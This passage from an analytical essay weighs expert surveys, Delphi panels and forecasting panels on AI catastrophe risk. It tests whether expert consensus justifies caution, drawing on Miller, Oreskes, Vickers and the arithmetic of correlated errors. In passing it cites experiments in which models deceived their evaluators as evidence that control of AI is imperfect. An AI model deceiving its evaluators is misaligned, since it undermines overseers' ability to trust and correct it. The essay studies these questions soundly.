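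Comparing sectors is a slightly better test, and if anything it suggests the opposite. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, the people closest to the most advanced models were the most confident about the path to automated research. But "industry" covers very different jobs. The industry respondents in Field's earlier survey, who may have included few people from frontier companies, mostly doubted that existing methods could produce AGI.

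A defender of the trough could reply that company researchers are one step removed, because each relies on work that colleagues did. One engineer prepares the data, another trains the model and a third tests it for dangerous abilities. This reply saves the theory but makes it very hard to test. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of scientists who build computer models of the climate, Lahsen raised much the same objection, that the makers of such models are difficult to tell apart from the users. Lahsen also found that the modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their models' shortcomings. So even if the builders of AI were the most uncertain group, they would not necessarily be the best judges of AI.

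ESPAI might allow a proper test, because half of its respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. A person who answers 2030, 2035 and 2040 is much more certain than one who answers 2030, 2060 and 2150. AI Impacts could compare the width of these ranges between company researchers and academics, and between people who work on large models and people who don't.

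### The forecasting record

Some of the ESPAI forecasts can already be checked. Respondents gave even odds that AI would be able to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones within 27 years, and OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later. The error is slightly larger than those figures suggest, because the question asked when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

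The respondents had also expected it to be 22 years before AI could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house. They expected the wiring ten years before the Millennium problem, which was probably the wrong order.

A forecast isn't necessarily bad because the event came early. If the yearly chance of success were constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% after 27 years, the chance of success within the first three years would be about 7%, which is low but not negligible. But a forecaster who had given a 50% chance of success within three years would have assigned about seven times as much probability to what happened, and so deserves more trust on such questions. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor forecasts can still be quite accurate. That works when individual errors cancel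 out, but here most respondents seem to have erred in the same direction.

These experts misjudged how soon AI would gain certain abilities, but that doesn't show they also underestimated the risk of extinction. Whether people will keep control of a very capable AI is a separate question, and someone could be badly wrong about timing but right about control. A poor record is a reason to give their risk estimates less weight, whether those estimates are too high or too low. A sceptic who cites the record to dismiss their alarm should also admit that, on mathematics, they expected too little of AI.

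The error does suggest a higher risk if fast progress is itself dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from a panel that it questions repeatedly. The institute asked for the chance of a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years:

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
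|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly up to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Panel members on both sides of the argument thought faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. An ESPAI respondent who shares that view, and who assumed in 2023 that AI would not master mathematics until 2050, now has a reason to raise their estimate of the risk. Many respondents may not share that view, since their risk estimates fell between 2022 and 2023 even as they came to expect advanced AI sooner.

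### Delphi studies and forecasting panels

In the Delphi method, organisers ask a panel of experts for ratings and written reasons, show everyone the others' anonymous answers, and then ask again. Unlike a one-off poll, this lets respondents correct an answer if they misread a question or forgot an important consideration. Anonymity should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Panel members may still drift towards the average simply because they can see it, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first.

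Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The panel estimated the severity of harm over the next five years from each of 24 kinds of risk, ranging from false information to weapons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

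The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. A bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so a 10% chance of catastrophe in this study is very different from a 10% chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes to them could move a risk above or below 10%. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

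The numbers also look high when taken together. If eighteen risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks are not independent, since one AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings, but experts who rate risks one at a time may not notice how high a combined probability their answers imply.

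The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters' reputations don't depend on AI, so their agreement with the experts is hard to attribute to the kind of selection that determines who attends a summit of safety leaders. But the event could be quite small by the standards of this debate, such as one caused by an AI error in a power grid or transport system. Panel members named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as the most likely causes.

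Those experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. Combined with the 62%, this implies a chance of about 15% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave an average of 21.5% to a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone by late 2030, which is a higher probability for a mostly more severe event, from a single kind of risk, in slightly less time. Some of the difference comes from comparing a mean with a median, and some from the intangible harms that only the Delphi panel counted. The rest probably comes from who sat on each panel and how the questions divided up the future. Having experts answer in repeated rounds and give written reasons evidently doesn't make such figures agree across panels.

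Some of the forecasting panel's questions will soon have definite answers, which gives it an advantage over a poll on extinction or a Delphi study of broad harms. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

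## From expert agreement to a case for caution

Campaigners for slower AI development often argue that experts agree it is dangerous. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Most of the relevant experts see a serious danger in AI.
2. These experts are well placed to judge it.
3. They agree because of the evidence, and not because of selection, interest or imitation.
4. A danger of that size justifies restraint.

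Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only 41% sure that all four are true. That doesn't mean restraint is probably a mistake, because there may be good reasons for it that don't depend on expert agreement.

### Whether experts see a danger and can judge it

Premise 1 depends mainly on how large a probability counts as serious. In ESPAI 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but only 38% gave it at least 10%. An opponent can accept both figures and still deny the premise by counting only probabilities of at least 10% as serious. An opponent can also argue that if worried researchers were somewhat more likely to reply, the true share giving at least 5% might be below half. The best answer is that if the true share were 45%, the premise would be false as worded, but a government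 that would act on 55% would have little reason to ignore it.

Premise 2 is harder to defend. Nobody has seen people lose control of a superintelligent machine, so we can't know from experience how often it happens. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *Why Should We Trust Science?*, compares scientists to plumbers. We trust plumbers with our pipes because they have the training and usually a good record, but we wouldn't ask them to nurse us. AI researchers are trained in how models learn, but they have no record of predicting catastrophes, and they badly misjudged how soon AI would master mathematics. Oreskes also wants scientists to exercise restraint on subjects outside their expertise, which for AI researchers include how armies and governments would respond to a dangerous AI.

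Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that every policy relies on somebody's guess. A government that rushes a technology is guessing that the harm will be small, and careful regulation also rests on a guess about harm. She thinks that when there is no trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide.

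That is a good defence of the weaker premise that AI researchers are better placed than most people to judge part of the danger. Grace doesn't claim much more. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks the right response is often to do more dedicated analysis urgently, rather than to act on the exact numbers.

### When agreement comes from knowledge

The argument needs premise 3 because scientists sometimes agree on things that are false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists broadly agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, gives several unrelated reasons why they kept believing it. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the rival theory that bacteria were responsible. Accepted physiology made it seem unlikely that bacteria could live in so much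 acid. Drug companies made much more money from antacids, which patients had to keep taking, than they would have made from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to make his colleagues reconsider. He and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2005.

This mistake needed no coordination, because a reputation, a plausible theory and a commercial interest all happened to favour the same wrong answer. A consensus can therefore be false even when its members have different reasons for joining it.

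Scientists may also present a consensus they don't have. In 1956 leading American geneticists drafted a report for the National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. They disagreed considerably about safe doses, but according to Miller, who draws on the work of John Beatty, they hid this from readers. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

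Miller argues that agreement is a sign of knowledge only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He proposes three conditions that together make this likely, and says that a group can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Miller uses the term "social calibration" for the condition that people must agree about the same thing, by the same standards of evidence. The document governments adopted at a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo arguably failed this condition, because each delegation could interpret "women's empowerment" and "family planning" in its own way. Surveys are especially prone to this problem. Miller discusses Steve Fuller's view that people who answer a poll reach only an "accidental" consensus, since each has private reasons and may understand the question differently. AI Impacts tried to prevent misunderstandings by having test respondents talk aloud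 while answering the questions. But respondents could still mean different things by "disempowerment", and small changes in wording changed the figures.

Apparent consilience of evidence means that the consensus draws on varied lines of evidence that seem to agree. For AI, these include theoretical arguments about what advanced systems would try to do, experiments in which models deceived their evaluators, and incidents such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. All three suggest that control of AI is imperfect. But they concern existing systems or rest on assumptions about future ones, and LeCun interprets the incidents as engineering failures. Most ESPAI respondents gave their answers long before the incidents, so the incidents can't explain their estimates, though they may support them now.

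Miller illustrates his remaining condition, social diversity, with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. The studies use several methods and all agree, but tobacco companies paid for every one of them, so knowledge isn't the best explanation for the agreement. AI is almost the reverse, because many of the people who report the danger work for the companies that make the product. A tobacco company's chemists would have been unusually believable if they had warned the public about smoking. The comparison is imperfect, because warnings about AI can also make it sound powerful, which may attract customers. The field is not very diverse in other respects. For example, only about a tenth of the people invited to take ESPAI were women. Miller thinks diversity also guards against influences that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a clinical trial.

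Oreskes reaches a similar view from the way scientists work. She bases trust in science on its sustained engagement with the world and on its social character. By social character she means peer review, conferences, tenure decisions and the continued testing of published claims by people who try to build on them. These procedures make it harder for one person's preferences to prevail. She therefore looks for consensus in the peer-reviewed literature rather than in the press or on social media.

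By her standard, a survey of opinions is weak evidence even when a journal publishes it. Reviewers of the ESPAI paper could check how Grace and colleagues chose their sample and calculated their medians, but no reviewer asked the respondent who answered 20% to justify that number. The argument for AI risk has had some of this scrutiny, because researchers have criticized and defended papers about it, but most of the respondents whose answers produced the 5% median had not taken part in that debate.

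### Vickers's threshold

Peter Vickers thinks outsiders can recognise established science without examining the evidence. Vickers (2022) proposes in *What is future-proof science?* that a claim will last for ever if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. He says nobody has ever overturned a claim that met these criteria. In a post on OUPblog, he adds that the consensus must be "born of scientific labour", so a hunch shared by 95% of scientists would not count.

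The history is difficult to check because nobody polled gastroenterologists in 1970. If someone cites the ulcer theory against Vickers, he can reply that it might have had only 90% support, or that too few kinds of scientist had considered it. His requirement that the community be international seems useful. From the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A poll of American geologists alone might have found strong agreement on a mistaken view.

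Vickers's later survey makes the 95% figure look too exact, since only 93.2% of respondents agreed that the viral cause of Covid-19 was beyond reasonable doubt. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some respondents think nothing in science is beyond doubt, and that others enjoy being contrary or weren't paying attention. They propose using the result as a baseline, so that a similarly worded survey about another claim would not need to exceed 93% to show a solid consensus. At Argentina's national research council, only 78% agreed. When Vickers and colleagues surveyed the council again, using a Spanish statement that scientific evidence "shows" a virus to be the cause, over 99% agreed.

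Nowhere near 93% of experts agree on any one probability of extinction from AI, and far fewer agree that AI will cause extinction. The danger is therefore not an established fact by Vickers's test. But that test is meant to identify claims that people can safely stop doubting, and a government needs far less certainty than that to take precautions. When biologists halted their experiments in 1974, the danger was not an established fact either.

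### A thousand opinions that count as ten

Miller repeats an example from Alvin Goldman about a group that blindly follows a guru. The agreement of a thousand such followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Most scientists are somewhere between blind followers and complete strangers, and a formula from statistics covers these cases.

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of any two experts, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the group's average is then

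σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the errors are unrelated, this is just σ²/n, so a bigger group keeps getting more precise. To find how many independent experts would be as precise as the correlated group, call that number m and set σ²/m equal to the expression above. The result is

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.1, m is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten. The table shows m for other cases.

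| Average correlation of errors | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | 10,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

However many experts there are, m can't exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

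ESPAI's 2,778 answers give a precise picture of what the respondents think. The formula applies when someone treats the average answer as evidence about AI itself. For that purpose, 2,778 respondents whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten whose errors are independent.

Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors are, because measuring the errors requires knowing the right answer. But the correlation is unlikely to be zero, since AI researchers learn from the same textbooks, read the same papers and use the same models, and most of them erred in the same direction about mathematics. They also hear each other's opinions. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites evidence that people's predictions become more correlated when they can see other people's, and that the group can become less accurate. Open letters may have this effect, because a letter that lets worried engineers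 discover each other also makes their later survey answers less independent. Letters can't fully explain the survey results, though, since the ESPAI median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, long before the famous letters of 2023.

The formula also describes only the precision of an average, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that it doesn't by itself limit what a group can gain from majority voting. *Odds Law* (2026) explains that the limit comes from shared influences that can make most experts wrong together. If shared influences make experts less reliable but still leave each of them more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group will nearly always be right. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a whole field has accepted a false assumption, in which case each member has only a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly,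 and that otherwise each has a 70% chance. The majority of a very large group will then be right about 90% of the time, and adding more members won't improve on that. The belief that bacteria couldn't survive in stomach acid was an assumption of this kind.

Some dependence between experts is harmless or even useful. Miller argues, against Goldman's emphasis on independence, that scientists who criticise one another's reasoning often reach better conclusions than they would alone. A researcher who looks hard for a mistake in Hinton's argument and finds none adds support to his view, even though the argument came from him, while one who accepts the view because Hinton is famous does not.

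Surveying different kinds of people therefore helps much more than surveying more people of the same kind. With a correlation of 0.1, increasing a group from 1,000 to 10,000 raises m by less than 0.1. Adding a second group of 1,000 whose errors are unrelated to the first group's would raise m from about ten to about twenty. Virologists, security engineers and forecasters with good records could contribute more than another 9,000 conference authors, even if each knew somewhat less about AI.

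The best defense of premise 3 is that people with different jobs and opposing interests are concerned about AI, including academics who own no AI shares. This makes pure self-interest or imitation an unlikely explanation for the concern. But it doesn't show that knowledge is the best explanation, and premise 3 has the least support of the four premises.

### The comparison with climate science

People who think AI researchers agree that AI is dangerous sometimes compare them with climate scientists. Several studies have found at least 97% agreement among climate scientists that humans are warming the planet. Researchers measured that agreement in two main ways.

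One way to measure agreement was to review the literature. In 2004 Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of papers on climate change and found none that rejected the consensus. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified nearly 12,000 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of the warming, and 97% of the rest attributed it to people. Critics complained about the papers that took no position, but authors seldom restate what their readers already accept. Few astronomy papers, for example, mention that the Earth goes round the Sun. Such a review counts peer-reviewed claims, but it counts a prolific author many times.

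The other way was to survey scientists and report the specialists separately. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed about 3,100 earth scientists for a 2009 paper, and 82% said that human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures. Of the 77 who specialised in climate and published mostly on it, 75 (97%) agreed. Like the AI surveys, these have a problem with non-response. Vickers and colleagues note that even the leading climate survey had a response rate of only 25%. They also note that someone could get a very high figure by asking only scientists who wrote reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, just as asking only safety researchers could give a high estimate of AI risk.

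The climate consensus is based on physical evidence, so a low response rate in those surveys doesn't undermine it. Scientists have measured the rise in temperature and carbon dioxide, and the mix of carbon isotopes in the air shows that much of the added carbon came from fossil fuels. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the air near the ground has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. Together, these findings provide the consilience that Miller wants.

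Climate scientists who agree that people caused the warming are explaining something that has already happened, whereas AI researchers who estimate the chance of extinction are forecasting what machines that don't exist yet will do in a society that will have changed by then. Doctors can similarly agree that a patient has pneumonia but disagree about the chance that the patient will die. Climate scientists also disagree more about the future, such as how much damage a given amount of emissions will have done by 2100. Those forecasts are a fairer comparison for the risk figures in ESPAI.

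Some claims about AI do resemble the claim about warming. Investigators could ask researchers whether current models sometimes deceive their evaluators, or whether anyone has a method that reliably prevents this, and compare the answers with published experiments. They might well find a consensus, which would be much stronger evidence than a median of guesses about extinction. But people who demand the same kind of evidence for the catastrophe itself as for warming are asking for data that would exist only after the catastrophe had begun.

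### Two people who both say 5%

Suppose two people both think AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a ten-year pause would reduce this to 4%. Both also expect AI to save ten million lives a year through better medicine, so they think the pause would lead to 100 million deaths. The first person counts only the deaths of people now alive. Cutting the risk to eight billion people by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, which is fewer than 100 million, so she opposes the pause. The second thinks extinction would be far worse than eight billion separate deaths, because nobody would ever be born again, so he supports the pause.

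They agree on every fact but disagree about how much future generations matter, and AI researchers have no special authority on that question. Someone else might reject the whole calculation, arguing that companies have no right to impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. So even if everyone accepted the first three premises, they could reasonably disagree about premise 4.

The main objection to premise 4 is that it mentions only the size of the danger. Restraint also has to reduce the danger, and by enough to outweigh its drawbacks, as Max More pointed out to Bill Joy in 2000. There is a good reply for the milder requests, because they don't have to achieve much. Suppose that tools for verifying a slowdown cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9%. By the first person's way of counting, that is worth eight million lives, at $1,250 each. Rich countries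 routinely pay far more to save a life. A sceptic would have to argue that the tools would achieve practically nothing, or that governments would misuse them. The reply is much weaker for a long pause, which may delay medicines, and weaker still for a permanent ban.

### Caution without consensus

Another case for caution hardly uses premises 1 and 3. If a fifth of the engineers who inspected a dam thought it might well burst, the people living below it would want the water lowered without waiting for the other engineers to agree. On this view, credible disagreement about a catastrophe is enough to justify caution, and the people who want to continue need a consensus.

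Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that 20% of experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, the others put it at 0.1%, and nobody can tell who is right. Someone who gives every expert equal weight should put the risk at about 4%. If the survey overrepresented the worried experts and their true share were only 10%, the risk would still be about 2%. Non-response bias could easily turn a majority into a minority, but it makes much less difference here. On this view, a government doesn't need experts to agree before it takes precautions, so the geneticists of 1956 could have published their disagreement.

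The usual objection is that this reasoning would halt almost any technology, since every major invention has had educated opponents and anyone with enough imagination can describe how a new machine might end the world. Defenders can answer that they mean only catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, which leaves out cars and television. But Joy's warning in 2000 about self-copying nanotechnology would have met that restriction, so the word "credible" has to exclude some warnings. The engineers in the dam example have at least inspected the dam, but "credible" is hard to define in general without returning to the questions the argument was meant to avoid, such as whether the experts know what they are talking about and whether their opinions are independent.

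The other half of the reply is that delay also harms people. If AI would cure a disease five years sooner, the deaths of patients in those five years matter as much as deaths from an accident. The equal-weight calculation above includes only the danger, so it can show that the danger is worth spending money on, but not that stopping is better than continuing. Disagreement among experts is therefore a strong argument for investigating, keeping watch and preparing the means to stop, because these will have cost little if the worriers are wrong. To justify a halt, people still need to estimate what they would lose by it.

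### Who has to prove what

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence puts the burden of proof on developers by making "broad scientific consensus" on safety, along with public support, a condition for lifting the prohibition. This matters most when experts are divided. For example, if 60% of experts thought a planned system was safe and 40% did not, the same evidence would allow a company to build it if critics had to prove danger, but not under the statement.

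Governments often put the burden of proof on producers, as when they require trials before a company may sell a new drug. In Hardin's announcement, Stuart Russell defended the statement in similar terms, pointing out that the developers themselves see a significant chance that superintelligence will cause human extinction.

Dean Ball, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* nine months later, strongly disliked the condition. Mowshowitz reproduces much of the argument that followed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a simple declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he did not see how existing research could continue under an "until proven safe" rule. He also feared that enforcing the rule worldwide would require a dangerously powerful global body. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, was surprised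 because he assumed the drafters had added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Max Tegmark replied that reformers could rightly demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement.

Tegmark is right that people can state an aim before they have a plan, but Ball raises a good question about research. Engineers learned to make aircraft safe largely by flying them and investigating the crashes. If losing control of a superintelligence once would be fatal, nobody can collect evidence that way. Developers would have to test weaker systems and argue that the results also hold for stronger ones, and much of the disagreement among experts is about whether they do. A rule that also prohibited the weaker systems could prevent anyone from producing the evidence needed to lift it.

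Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doesn't believe anyone can prove that a superintelligence is safe. He thinks developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. Yoshua Bengio, also a signatory, said in the announcement that scientists must learn to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone tries to misuse them, a standard that hardly any useful machine meets. The signatories therefore agree that a consensus is necessary, but not on what scientists would have to believe.

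A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions, since people have panicked about nearly all of them. Those panics concern public support, which is a separate condition from scientists' agreement on safety. Scientists broadly agree that commercial aircraft and many vaccines are safe, but they reached that agreement after people had used them.

### A survey that could show consensus on safety

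If a government adopted the statement's condition, someone would have to find out whether scientists had reached a consensus. A survey could help, but it would have to be quite different from existing ones.

Researchers would have to ask about a particular system and a published account of its safeguards, and give a numerical threshold for acceptable risk. One expert may call a system safe if the chance of losing control of it is below 1%, and another only if it is below one in a million. Researchers would also need to define "superintelligence" in a way that respondents could apply. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported the statement as a call to suspend work on artificial general intelligence, which usually means a much less capable system than superintelligence. The Argentine result shows how much wording can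 matter, since a change from 78% to over 99% would be enough to determine whether a prohibition is lifted or kept.

The choice of respondents would be just as contentious, because company researchers and safety specialists each have their own biases. Investigators could survey both and publish each group's results separately, so that readers could see whether agreement held among people with nothing to gain. They could also include a control statement that hardly anyone disputes, and use the level of agreement with it as the benchmark instead of a fixed 95%.

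Such a survey would need a much higher response rate than usual. With the 34% response rate that Vickers and colleagues achieved, 95% agreement among respondents guarantees only that at least 32% of the scientists invited agree. With a 90% response rate, it would guarantee at least 85%. Their network is the closest existing tool for such a survey, but it would have to add scientists in industry. Its organisers were also still looking for permanent funding in January 2025 (Linköping University, 2025).

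People would also answer a survey differently if it had legal consequences. Nobody gained or lost anything by agreeing that a virus causes Covid-19. If 95% agreement would let a company release a product worth billions, the company would have a reason to fund sympathetic researchers. An opponent who privately thought the product safe could tick "disagree" to help block it. The investigators could discourage this by requiring written reasons and having other experts examine them, as a scientific assessment panel does. That would also provide some of the critical scrutiny that Oreskes thinks makes agreement trustworthy.

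Even a consensus could leave a considerable risk. If 95 of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and the other five put it at 10%, the level of agreement would meet Vickers's threshold, but the average estimate would be about one in 200. Before lifting the prohibition, a government would need to know why those five disagreed.
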